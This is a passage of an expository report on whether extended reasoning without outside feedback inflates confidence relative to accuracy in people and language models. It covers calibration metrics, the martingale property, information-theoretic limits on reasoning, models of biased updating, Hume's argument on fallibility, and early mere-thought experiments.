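# Deliberation without feedback as a source of overconfidence in people and machines

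## What the question is and how overconfidence is measured

Deliberation without feedback is extended reasoning during which the reasoner receives no new evidence, outcome, independent criticism or mechanical check. Examples include a juror lying awake thinking about a verdict, an analyst working on a forecast for a week without opening a new document, and the many language models that now write thousands of words of reasoning before answering a question. Psychologists, clinicians and machine-learning researchers have each studied part of how this affects confidence, meaning the probability a reasoner gives to its answer being right.

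The hypothesis is that reasoning without outside input raises confidence, and that it raises confidence more than it raises accuracy. Only the second claim concerns overconfidence, which is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right.

Showing that deliberation raises confidence is easy, but it doesn't by itself show that deliberation increases overconfidence, which is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy. Suppose an hour's thought raises someone's average confidence from 70% to 90%. If accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, the gap grows from 10 points to 28, so the person has become more overconfident. If accuracy rises to 80%, the gap is still 10 points. Someone who starts out underconfident, 50% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, can even become better calibrated by growing more confident without changing any answers.

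Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, notes that most experimental manipulations in perception move confidence and accuracy together. A sharper image, for example, makes people both surer and more often right. Rahnev calls the exception a confidence-accuracy dissociation, in which one condition produces higher confidence with equal or lower accuracy. In memory research, people expect to remember words in a larger font better, but they barely do. Such dissociations are rare and often moderate in size, so people feeling surer after thinking is not enough reason to assume one. Rahnev also cautions that overconfidence measured at a single moment may reflect only a habit of giving high ratings, so a researcher has to compare more thinking with less to show that thinking causes overconfidence.

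### What counts as feedback

A reasoner can learn that it is wrong from four outside sources: an outcome (it rains on a day forecast to be dry), new evidence, an independent critic, or a mechanical check such as a test suite or proof checker. It can also check itself by rereading, redoing a sum another way, or arguing the opposite case. Self-checks catch real errors, but their weakness is that the reasoner usually still holds the belief that led to the mistake.

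Papers disagree about what counts as external feedback. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of self-improvement in small language models, calls feedback intrinsic when it relies only on the model's existing knowledge, and extrinsic when it draws on outside sources, tools or metrics. This distinction is less clear when the feedback comes from a second model trained as a critic. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, classifies trained critics as external feedback, along with search engines and code interpreters. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) counts a stronger model as external information but puts models fine-tuned for correction in a separate category. The classification matters because a critic built from the same base model as the model it evaluates may well miss the same errors.

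A second disagreement concerns information. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats a debate among language models as a closed system if no outside evidence re-enters it, but not if the prompts repeat the original evidence at every round. By that standard, a juror who rereads the trial notes has left the closed system, even though the notes contain nothing new. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) instead argues that computation cannot create information about the world that the inputs lack, but that more computation can improve access to the information they contain. For example, someone who multiplies 37 by 48 on paper learns the product without receiving any new evidence.

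A practical test of a check against overconfidence is whether it can show the reasoner to be wrong using evidence that the reasoner's own error did not influence. Running a program passes this test, but rereading mostly does not. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, but treats calibration as an exception for a related reason. A model cannot determine on its own whether its answers are correct, so the training needs an external source of truth.

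### Four measures on ten answers

A reasoner answers ten quiz questions. It is 90% sure of each of five answers and gets four right. It is 60% sure of each of the other five and gets two right.

A reasoner is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. The reasoner in this example is miscalibrated in both groups. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

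Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group regardless of its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting by group size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group and $N$ is the total number of answers. The gaps are 10 and 20 points and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15.

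The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared differences add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average level of confidence. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. A score of 0.5 is chance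 level and 1 is perfect discrimination.

Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence.

| Confidence in the two groups | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 100% and 70% | 25 points | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.71 |
| 60% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.71 |

If confidence rises from 90% and 60% to 100% and 70% and no more answers are right, that is the simplest case of the hypothesis. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same, and a study that reported only AUROC would miss the effect. ECE has a different weakness. A reasoner who gives every answer 60% confidence, when 60% are right, has a perfect ECE but can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this problem in *Calibration as a First-Class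 Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and warn that ECE also changes with the choice of groups. The Brier score avoids the first problem because only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimize it. With confidences of 90% and 30%, overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other, so the overall gap is zero while the ECE is still 0.10. But ECE ignores sign, so a rising ECE may mean growing underconfidence, and a claim about overconfidence needs the signed gap as well.

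These conflicts also occur in real data. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the language model GLM-4 with GLM-Z1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering. On hard multiple-choice mathematics, GLM-Z1 had the better Brier score (0.216 against 0.256) but the worse AUROC (0.633 against 0.681). This happened because models without the long reasoning tended to state 95% confidence when their result appeared among the options and 85% when it did not and they had to pick the nearest one. Both values were far too high, but the difference between them was enough to rank the answers fairly well.

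### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence has several meanings, one of which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three types. A student overestimates her score if she thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three. She overplaces herself if she thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of what one knows, and the standard test asks people for a range that is 90% likely to contain a quantity such as the length of the Nile. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports that such ranges contain the true value as little as 50% of the time.

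The most common method does not distinguish overestimation from overprecision. An experimenter asks someone whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then asks how sure they are. A person who is too sure is both overestimating their success on that item and being overprecise about the fact, and no later analysis can separate the two. About 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted used this method, as do most tests of language models.

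Some overestimation requires no bias, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Moore and Healy model a person who has finished a quiz but does not yet know her score, a clear case of missing feedback. She has an expectation from before the quiz and an imperfect gut feeling about how it went, and a sensible estimate falls between them. For example, she might expect 5 out of 10 but get 3 because the quiz was hard. If her gut feeling is accurate and she weighs it equally with her expectation, she will guess 4, which is too high. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. On an easy quiz, both errors reverse, so she underestimates her own score and concludes that she did better than the others.

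Hard questions lead even people who reason well to overestimate their performance, and they are also the questions people think about longest. Comparing long-pondered answers with quick ones is therefore largely comparing hard questions with easy ones. A fair test gives reasoners the same questions but different amounts of time.

### Extreme views and certain views

Many older experiments on thinking measured how extreme an attitude was, meaning how far it lay from neutral, rather than how confident people were in it. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, list several things that make attitudes more extreme, including simply having time to think about an issue, repeatedly expressing a view, and discussing it with like-minded people. These results are not good evidence that people also became more certain, because extremity and certainty correlate only modestly. For example, someone can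 love a new product while admitting to knowing very little about it.

In one experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, people listed their thoughts on an issue and then heard that they had listed more, or fewer, than most others. Those who believed they had thought more felt more certain of their attitudes. Attitude certainty combines the sense of knowing what one's view is with the sense that the view is correct, so it is not quite the same as confidence in the sense of a probability. Attitudes also usually can't be checked against a correct answer, so an experiment on them can support the claim that thinking makes people surer, but it cannot show that they have become overconfident.

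### How a language model reasons, and how to read its confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, trying alternatives, checking results and backtracking. Because each token depends on the text before it, the chain of thought can change the answer.

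The reasoning budget is the amount of such text a model may write, or is made to write, before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and a setting with levels from "none" to "xhigh" influences the number. Anthropic's *extended thinking* describes a stricter control, a maximum number of thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls this fixed budget a legacy feature and describes a newer approach in which the model determines whether to reason and how much, with an effort level as "soft guidance". AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists models that reject a fixed budget, including Claude Fable 5.1.

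OpenAI notes that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, so the length of a chain of thought partly reflects the difficulty of the question. Long-pondered answers pose the same problem for experimenters. Many models can also search or run code between stretches of reasoning, which gives them feedback, so a clean test has to switch these tools off.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. One is verbal confidence, which is what the model states when asked. For instance, Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten bins from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

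Answer-token probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in its answer. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. Longer answers tend to score lower because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.87 here. After a chain of thought, answer-token probability measures how likely the model is to write that answer given the reasoning it has already written, which may differ a good deal from the probability that the answer is right.

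Agreement across samples measures confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten attempts reach the same answer, the confidence is 70%. A model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) warns that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense insist that such measures of confidence are not interchangeable, and the labels for them can mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" refers to the tokens with which the model states its confidence, and "self-consistency" averages the confidence stated in the attempts that agree, so both are partly verbal measures. A finding that reasoning makes models overconfident is hard to interpret without knowing which measure increased.

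### Which studies can test the hypothesis

Formal theory can describe how a flawless reasoner would behave. For example, such a reasoner could never predict the direction of its own next change of mind (the martingale property). Whether a proof applies to real reasoners depends on its assumptions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) derives rising confidence with unchanged accuracy, but it comes close to assuming that conclusion, because in its model the first guess determines whether the answer is right and later reasoning cannot change it.

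Experiments on people thinking alone can test both parts of the hypothesis if the questions have correct answers. Clinical studies of rumination, which is repetitive, passive thinking about one's own distress, follow people's thinking for much longer but seldom have correct answers to score it against. Group discussion is a mixed case because each member hears new arguments, while the group as a whole learns nothing from outside. Experts' track records involve real outcomes and real stakes, but professions with quick feedback also tend to deal with more predictable things, so it is hard to tell whether feedback or predictability keeps weather forecasters calibrated.

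Language models allow the tightest control because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question many times with different reasoning budgets. The most informative designs split the results by correctness. *CALIBER* (2026) records confidence before and after reasoning, separately for right and wrong answers. Useful reasoning should raise confidence more for the right ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison in models that read images, using answer-token probability to measure confidence. It looks for a sign that reasoning isn't useful, which is that confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers. It is still an open question how far results on models apply to people.

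Trials of remedies come closest to testing the cause of overconfidence, because they restore one missing source of feedback, such as a critic or a test, and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy again. These trials also need more than one measure, since a remedy that made everyone less sure of everything would shrink the gap in an overconfident group without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

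## What theory predicts when a mind reasons on its own

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that a company will go bankrupt within the year. She plans to spend the evening thinking it over, without looking anything up, and she expects to be 80% sure by bedtime. If she trusts her own thinking, she should be 80% sure already.

This is the martingale property: a rational reasoner's expected future probability equals its present one. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability. If $H$ is the bankruptcy and $e$ is some thought that may or may not occur to her, then

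$$P(H) = P(H \mid e)\,P(e) + P(H \mid \neg e)\,P(\neg e)$$

A rational reasoner's present belief is an average of the beliefs she might end up with, each weighted by its probability. For example, if she is 70% confident, she might see a 60% chance of ending the evening at 90% and a 40% chance of ending it at 40%, which averages to 70%. Her confidence will probably rise, but if it falls, it will fall further. She can therefore sometimes predict the likely direction of her next change of mind, but she can't predict a net change, so the common claim that she can't predict the direction is slightly too strong.

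The condition about trust also matters. Someone who knows that she turns gloomy at night can expect to be 80% confident by bedtime and stay at 70% now without contradicting herself, because she doesn't consider the later belief better informed.

### Rising confidence that is not an error

The martingale property applies to a fixed claim, such as the bankruptcy, but not to confidence in whichever answer a person favours, because that answer can change. Before her evening of thought, the woman favours "bankrupt" at 70%. There is a 60% chance that she ends the evening favouring it at 90%, and a 40% chance that she switches to "not bankrupt" at 60%. Her average confidence in her favoured answer is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, which is eight points higher than before, although her expected probability of a bankruptcy is still 70%.

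If the thinking drew out real information, her higher average confidence is justified. She is right 90% of the time when she ends at 90% and 60% of the time when she ends at 60%, so her accuracy also rises from 70% to 78%. Any useful thinking raises a well-calibrated reasoner's average confidence and accuracy together.

Now suppose the evening's thoughts are noise, so the company has a 70% chance of failing whatever she thinks. She favours "bankrupt" in 60% of cases, where she is right 70% of the time, and "not bankrupt" in the rest, where she is right 30% of the time. Her accuracy falls to 54% while her confidence still rises to 78%, so she is overconfident by 24 points. Her average belief in the bankruptcy is still 70%, as the martingale property requires, which shows that a reasoner can satisfy this property and still be badly overconfident.

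That limits what a test based on the rule can show. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built one for language models. They take a model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning on many questions, and regress the change on the starting belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. A rational reasoner's slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment and found widely in the models they tested. The score needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on disputes about values or on events that haven't happened yet.

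But a positive score shows only that the starting and final beliefs are inconsistent, and either could be wrong. A model might give 60% or 40% at a glance, then work the problem through, settle on 90% or 10%, and be right nine times in ten. Its slope would be 3, which is very large, even though its final beliefs are perfectly calibrated. The slope can also miss a real error. If a model's reasoning added ten percentage points to its belief in every claim, the whole shift would go into $\beta_0$ and the score would be zero.

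### What thinking cannot add

Thinking can draw out information only if the reasoner already has it. Nothing in an obscure nineteenth-century botanist's name or work points to one birthday over another, so a reasoner has either picked up the date somewhere or doesn't know it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) call such answers arbitrary facts and prove a limit on how much a language model can improve on them by reasoning for longer.

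Their proof follows information about the answer along a chain:

$$A \rightarrow \hat{p} \rightarrow T_k \rightarrow \hat{R}$$

Here $A$ is the true answer, $\hat{p}$ is the trained model, $T_k$ is the transcript of $k$ rounds of prompts and responses, and $\hat{R}$ is the final answer. The truth can affect the model only through training. After that, the model and the procedure that prompts it produce the whole transcript without further access to the truth. The final answer depends only on the question, the transcript, and possibly some random choices.

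Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard result called the data-processing inequality holds that information about the start of such a chain can shrink from one link to the next but can never grow. With $c$ for the question, this gives

$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T_k \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$$

The right-hand side does not include the number of rounds, so the upper limit is the same for a thousand rounds of reasoning as for one. The theorem covers a long chain of thought, a vote among many separate attempts, and any method that asks the model follow-up questions about its earlier output. It holds even if the procedure can read the model's token probabilities. The same logic applies to a person if we replace the trained model with her memory at the moment she starts thinking.

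A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this ceiling on information into a floor on error. Let $K$ be the information about the answer that the trained model holds, in bits. If there are $m$ equally likely candidate answers, then

$$P(\text{error}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{K + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

For a birthday, $m$ is 365 and $\log_2 m$ is about 8.5, so a model with no information about the date must be wrong at least 88% of the time. A model with information about only the month has about 3.6 bits, which reduces the lower bound on its error rate to 46%.

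Both figures greatly understate how often the model would be wrong. Someone guessing a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, and someone who knows the month is still wrong about 29 times in 30. The inequality still holds for a yes-or-no question, but it rules out nothing because the floor is zero or less. Zhao and colleagues also give a version for candidates that aren't equally likely. If one answer is far more common than the rest, a model with no specific knowledge can do well by guessing it.

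The theorem limits accuracy but doesn't by itself predict that confidence will rise. It allows for a model that reasons about the botanist for an hour and concludes that it has no idea. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about a model's willingness to answer. If a model can get at most 12% of such questions right and it attempts 30% of them, it must get at least 18% wrong. If it attempts 90%, it must get at least 78% wrong. They observed that longer reasoning often made models attempt more questions, but they say their theory doesn't explain why. So the hypothesis that deliberating alone causes overconfidence also needs the premise that confidence rises even without new information.

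Zhao and colleagues call questions like the botanist's birthday information-limited, because the model has little or no information about the answer. On compute-limited questions, the model has the information but hasn't yet extracted it or worked out what follows. Many questions are a mixture of the two. A physics problem may require recalling a principle and then applying it, and more thinking can help with the application but can't supply a principle the model never learned. Access to a search engine changes the chain, because the transcript now draws on both the model and an outside source. That raises the ceiling, and in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, extra reasoning improved accuracy only when the model could search.

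### What thinking can work out

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with someone who knows exactly what program a computer runs but is uncertain about its output. If the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, thinking can't tell her how the coin landed. But she might instead be uncertain because the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, and she hasn't done the calculation. Thinking can then settle the question completely. Fano's inequality doesn't limit her accuracy in this second case, because the answer follows from the question and there is no missing fact to learn.

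Standard probability theory is poorly suited to this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the digit in question is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic anything implies a mathematical truth. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner would gain nothing from further thought, and only new evidence would change its probabilities.

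Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, proposed a less demanding standard. A claim counts as possible for a person until she knows that it is false, and her probabilities have to respect only the implications she has noticed. She can put 10% on the digit being a 7, then change her mind after doing the calculation, without being irrational at either point. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this standard doesn't settle what her probabilities should be before she finds a proof.

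Garrabrant and colleagues base their own answer on an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share worth one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that such a reasoner learns, for example, to assign a probability of about 10% to a far-off digit of π being a 7.

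It also obeys a version of the martingale property that covers thinking as well as new evidence:

$$P_n(\phi_n) \;\approx\; E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big]$$

On day $n$, a logical inductor's probability for a claim is close to what it expects that probability to be on the later day $f(n)$, and the gap shrinks to zero in the limit. A person follows the same rule if she expects to be 80% sure of something by bedtime and so is about 80% sure now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a related presentation of the theory, interprets this result to mean that a logical inductor does not expect its later beliefs to err, on net, in any particular direction. The inductor also trusts those beliefs. Roughly, if it learned that it would one day be more than 95% sure of a claim, it would immediately assign the claim a probability of at least 95%.

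The logical inductor receives feedback, as this report defines it, because the deductive process keeps supplying proved theorems that settle its old bets, much as a proof checker running in the background would. This result is therefore a weaker defence of solitary thought than it looks.

Without timely results, even this reasoner can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the claims in a block are true or false together, depending on a digit of π that nobody can feasibly compute. The reasoner is right to put 50% on each claim, yet a billion in a row may turn out true, leaving it with a poor record over that stretch. Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee that the average error shrinks to zero only if the share of true claims settles down, or if the reasoner can find out how earlier cases ended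 before it has to predict the next one. Most of these guarantees also hold only in the limit and may take extremely long to arrive, so they offer little reassurance about one person reasoning for one evening.

### Five reasons that may be one

Solitary thinkers often feel they have collected evidence because they have thought of several reasons. The more those reasons overlap, the less support they provide together.

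Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and someone comes up with five reasons for it, each of which alone would raise the odds to 2 to 1. If the reasons are independent, she should multiply 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 to get odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. If all five restate one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. Treating the restatements as independent would make her overconfident by 30 percentage points.

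Most real cases fall between these extremes. A common approximation replaces the number of reasons, $n$, with an effective number that depends on the correlation $r$ between them:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With five reasons and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.67. The odds are then $2^{1.67}$, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. The formula is exact if the reasons behave like equally noisy readings of one quantity, with normally distributed errors that are all equally correlated. People's actual reasons don't fit these conditions so neatly, so 76% is best taken as an illustration.

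The effect grows as thinking continues. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty reasons give odds of about 3.7 to 1 (79%), and adding more can never raise the odds above 4 to 1 (80%), because the effective number of reasons never exceeds two. A person who treated all twenty as independent would calculate odds of about a million to one.

Thoughts that draw on one mind's memory, and often on one initial assumption, probably overlap a good deal. The thinker can't easily estimate the overlap, since two reasons can feel quite different and still depend on the same half-remembered article. Counting the same evidence twice doesn't have to favour the original belief, though. Someone who keeps thinking of objections, and counts each one as new, will talk herself out of a sound view in the same way. To predict that confidence in the favoured answer will rise, a theory has to explain why most of the thoughts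 support that answer.

### Three models of inflated confidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) derives this lopsidedness from misread evidence. In the model, a person starts at even odds between two hypotheses, A and B, and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability $\theta$. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she misreads each signal against it as support with probability $q$, but she never misreads a supporting signal. She doesn't know that she does this, and otherwise she updates her beliefs perfectly.

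In one of their examples, $\theta$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.95, so she misreads nearly every contrary signal. After seven signals, she believes that four supported A and three supported B, and she puts the odds on A at 3 to 1. An observer who knew about her bias and these totals, but not the order of the signals, would think B more likely and put the odds on A at 0.63 to 1.

This is because her supporting signals carry almost no information. While she leans towards A, she will perceive support for it 98.75% of the time if A is true and 96.25% of the time if B is true. One more supporting signal should therefore multiply the odds on A by only about 1.03. The few contrary signals she does perceive are all real, and each should divide those odds by 3.

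Such a mixed record is rare when the bias is this strong. After seven signals, she would hold a probably false belief only slightly more than half a percent of the time. Such errors become common when the signals are weaker and the bias is milder. If $\theta$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.5, there is a 27% chance that after 50 signals she holds a belief the observer would consider probably false. More evidence may not correct her belief. When $\theta$ is 0.6 and she misreads more than one in six contrary signals, most of what she perceives will support a false belief once she holds it. She then has some chance of becoming permanently and almost completely certain of it.

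Rabin and Schrag show that people in their model are overconfident on average, because they have usually spent most of their time believing what they believe now. But someone who believed B for a long time and has only just switched to A is likely to be underconfident, because she probably misread a lot of evidence for A while she believed B.

The signals in the model are new evidence from outside, so applying it to pure thought takes an extra step. In a closer variant, which Rabin and Schrag discuss in a footnote, a person reinterprets all her past signals to fit her current view, as when somebody changes his mind and decides the signs were there all along. They doubted that people do this fully and knew of no psychological evidence either way. Full reinterpretation would increase the overconfidence and remove the underconfidence of people who have recently changed their minds. People thinking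 alone spend much of their time going back over old evidence, so how often they reinterpret it matters for the hypothesis.

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) explains overconfidence without assuming that people misread the evidence. In this model, a person faced with a two-option question draws a sample of considerations from memory, including hunches and loose associations, and picks the answer that most of them favour. Her confidence depends mainly on how well they agree. Like a statistician's confidence in a survey result, it reflects how likely she would be to reach the same answer again. Her confidence is therefore a measure of reliability, but experimenters score it against correctness, and Koriat attributes overconfidence to the gap between the two.

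A small calculation shows how longer thought could widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose that on every question 80% of the considerations in a person's memory favour one answer, and that this answer is right on 70% of questions. She draws considerations independently and chooses the answer that most of them favour. Her confidence equals the probability that she would make the same choice with a fresh sample.

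| Considerations sampled | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 62% |
| 3 | 81% | 66% |
| 7 | 94% | 69% |

More thinking makes her more accurate, but her accuracy can never exceed 70%, because her memory favors the wrong answer on the other 30% of questions. Meanwhile, her confidence approaches 100%. This is the pattern the hypothesis describes, and it arises even though she weighs every consideration fairly. It depends on the assumption that she treats agreement among her own thoughts as a sign of truth.

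Koriat has some evidence for that assumption. People matched pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They did better than chance and were right more often when they were more confident. But on items chosen so that most people would agree on the wrong match, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, which suggests that confidence followed what people tended to agree on, whether or not it was true.

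In the full model, however, thinking longer can also lower confidence. People use effort and delay as cues, so a slow, conflicted decision leaves them less sure. Koriat cites an experiment in which people asked to list four reasons for their answer were less confident than people asked to list one, presumably because the fourth reason was hard to find. But confidence also rises with the amount of information that comes to mind. Although the model accounts for overconfidence in general, experiments are needed to find out whether extra time raises or lowers confidence.

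In the commitment model from *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, a language model draws an initial hypothesis from what it learned in training, writes reasoning that all depends on that hypothesis, and then gives an answer and a confidence. Its confidence increases with the share of the reasoning that supports the hypothesis. If 40% of initial hypotheses are wrong and the language model never revises them, accuracy stays at 60% however long it reasons. If its confidence rises from 70% to 95% as the reasoning gets longer, its overconfidence grows from 10 percentage points to 35.

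The claim that confidence must climb rests on an assumption, as does the claim that accuracy can't change. The proof sketch relies on each new token being more likely to support the hypothesis because the model has already committed to it. To guarantee that confidence rises, this bias must get stronger as the text accumulates. If every token had an 80% chance of supporting the initial guess, the expected share of supporting text would be 80% after both ten tokens and two thousand, and confidence need not rise. A strengthening bias is plausible for a system that rereads its own output at every step, but the proof sketch assumes it without demonstrating it.

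Predicted overconfidence can be much smaller if the model is able to revise its initial guess. Suppose longer reasoning corrects half of the wrong initial guesses and spoils one in twenty of the right ones. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 77%, and a model that is 95% confident is overconfident by 18 points instead of 35. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* acknowledges that real models do change their answers partway through, especially when they reason at length, and in its own data the gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest with the most reasoning.

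These models lead to different predictions. If misreading is the cause, people who have recently changed their minds should be less overconfident than those who never wavered. If people rely on agreement among their thoughts, they should be most overconfident on questions where most people make the same mistake. If language models commit to an answer too early, they should give the same wrong answer at every reasoning budget.

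### Why a long argument might lower confidence

An older argument leads to the opposite prediction. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Book 1, Part 4, Section 1, David Hume argued that the rules of mathematics may be certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so even a proof deserves only as much trust as the person who carried it out. He observed that merchants lay out long accounts in a way that helps catch slips, rather than relying on the certainty of numbers.

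If an argument has twenty steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 82%. With a hundred steps, it is 37%. Someone who accepts every step at 99% and then feels 99% sure of the conclusion is seriously overconfident, and the error grows with the length of the argument.

The conclusion may still be true if the argument fails, of course. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, build this into a formula. Where $X$ is the claim and $S$ means that the argument about it is sound,

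$$P(X) = P(X \mid S)\,P(S) + P(X \mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S)$$

They were concerned with safety arguments that put the chance of a disaster at, say, one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the reasoning. The same formula lowers the confidence we should have in everyday claims. If an argument gives a claim a 99.9% probability, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and the claim would have a 50% probability without it, the probability should be about 95%. In the twenty-step case, with the same fallback of 50%, it is 91%.

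Hume went much further and argued that after we lower our confidence in a conclusion to allow for our own fallibility, we should ask how reliable that adjustment is, then how reliable that second judgement is, and so on. He thought each round of doubt weakens the belief until none of it is left.

This part of the argument is weaker. Doubts can shrink fast enough to leave a belief almost intact. If a belief loses 1% in the first round, 0.1% in the next, 0.01% in the one after and so on without end, about 98.9% of it remains. A second look may also show that the first discount was too harsh. The martingale property raises a further difficulty, because a reasoner who can foresee that reflection will wear a belief away should give it up now. Hume didn't expect anyone to do this. He thought people keep their beliefs because the mind can't sustain such strained reflection for long, which is a psychological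 explanation and doesn't justify the beliefs.

Hume also noticed that a mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he rereads it, more so when his friends approve, and most of all when the learned world accepts it. Some of the confidence he gains alone may be justified. Suppose a proof has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a careful reading would catch an existing error 60% of the time. After one reading that finds nothing, the chance that the proof is sound rises from 90% to 95.7%. A second such reading raises it to 98.3%, but only if that reading has its own 60% chance of catching an error the first one missed. If he would miss the same errors every time, the chance stays at 95.7% however often he rereads the proof.

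## Experiments on people thinking alone

Since the early 1970s, social psychologists have run experiments in which people spend a minute or two just thinking about something they already like or dislike, then rate it again. Their attitudes tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call the mere-thought effect. It is the best-known evidence that solitary thinking changes people's minds, but it concerns attitudes, which can't be scored as right or wrong. Only a few experiments have compared people's confidence with how good their answers were.

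### The mere-thought experiments

The work began with Sadler and Tesser's (1973) *Some Effects of Salience and Time Upon Interpersonal Hostility and Attraction*. According to Gladding's (2008) *Structure on Attitude Polarization*, each participant heard a recording of a supposed partner who either complimented or criticized them. Some participants then thought about the partner while others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the pleasant partner more, and the unpleasant partner less, than the distracted participants did.

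In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) used index cards instead of a recording. Sixty-four students read descriptions of fictitious people, each made up of four or eight adjectives, and rated the people from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). For each student, the experimenters picked two people the student had rated +3 or +4 and two rated −3 or −4. The student reread one card, handed it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking about that person or answering a general questionnaire before rating the person again.

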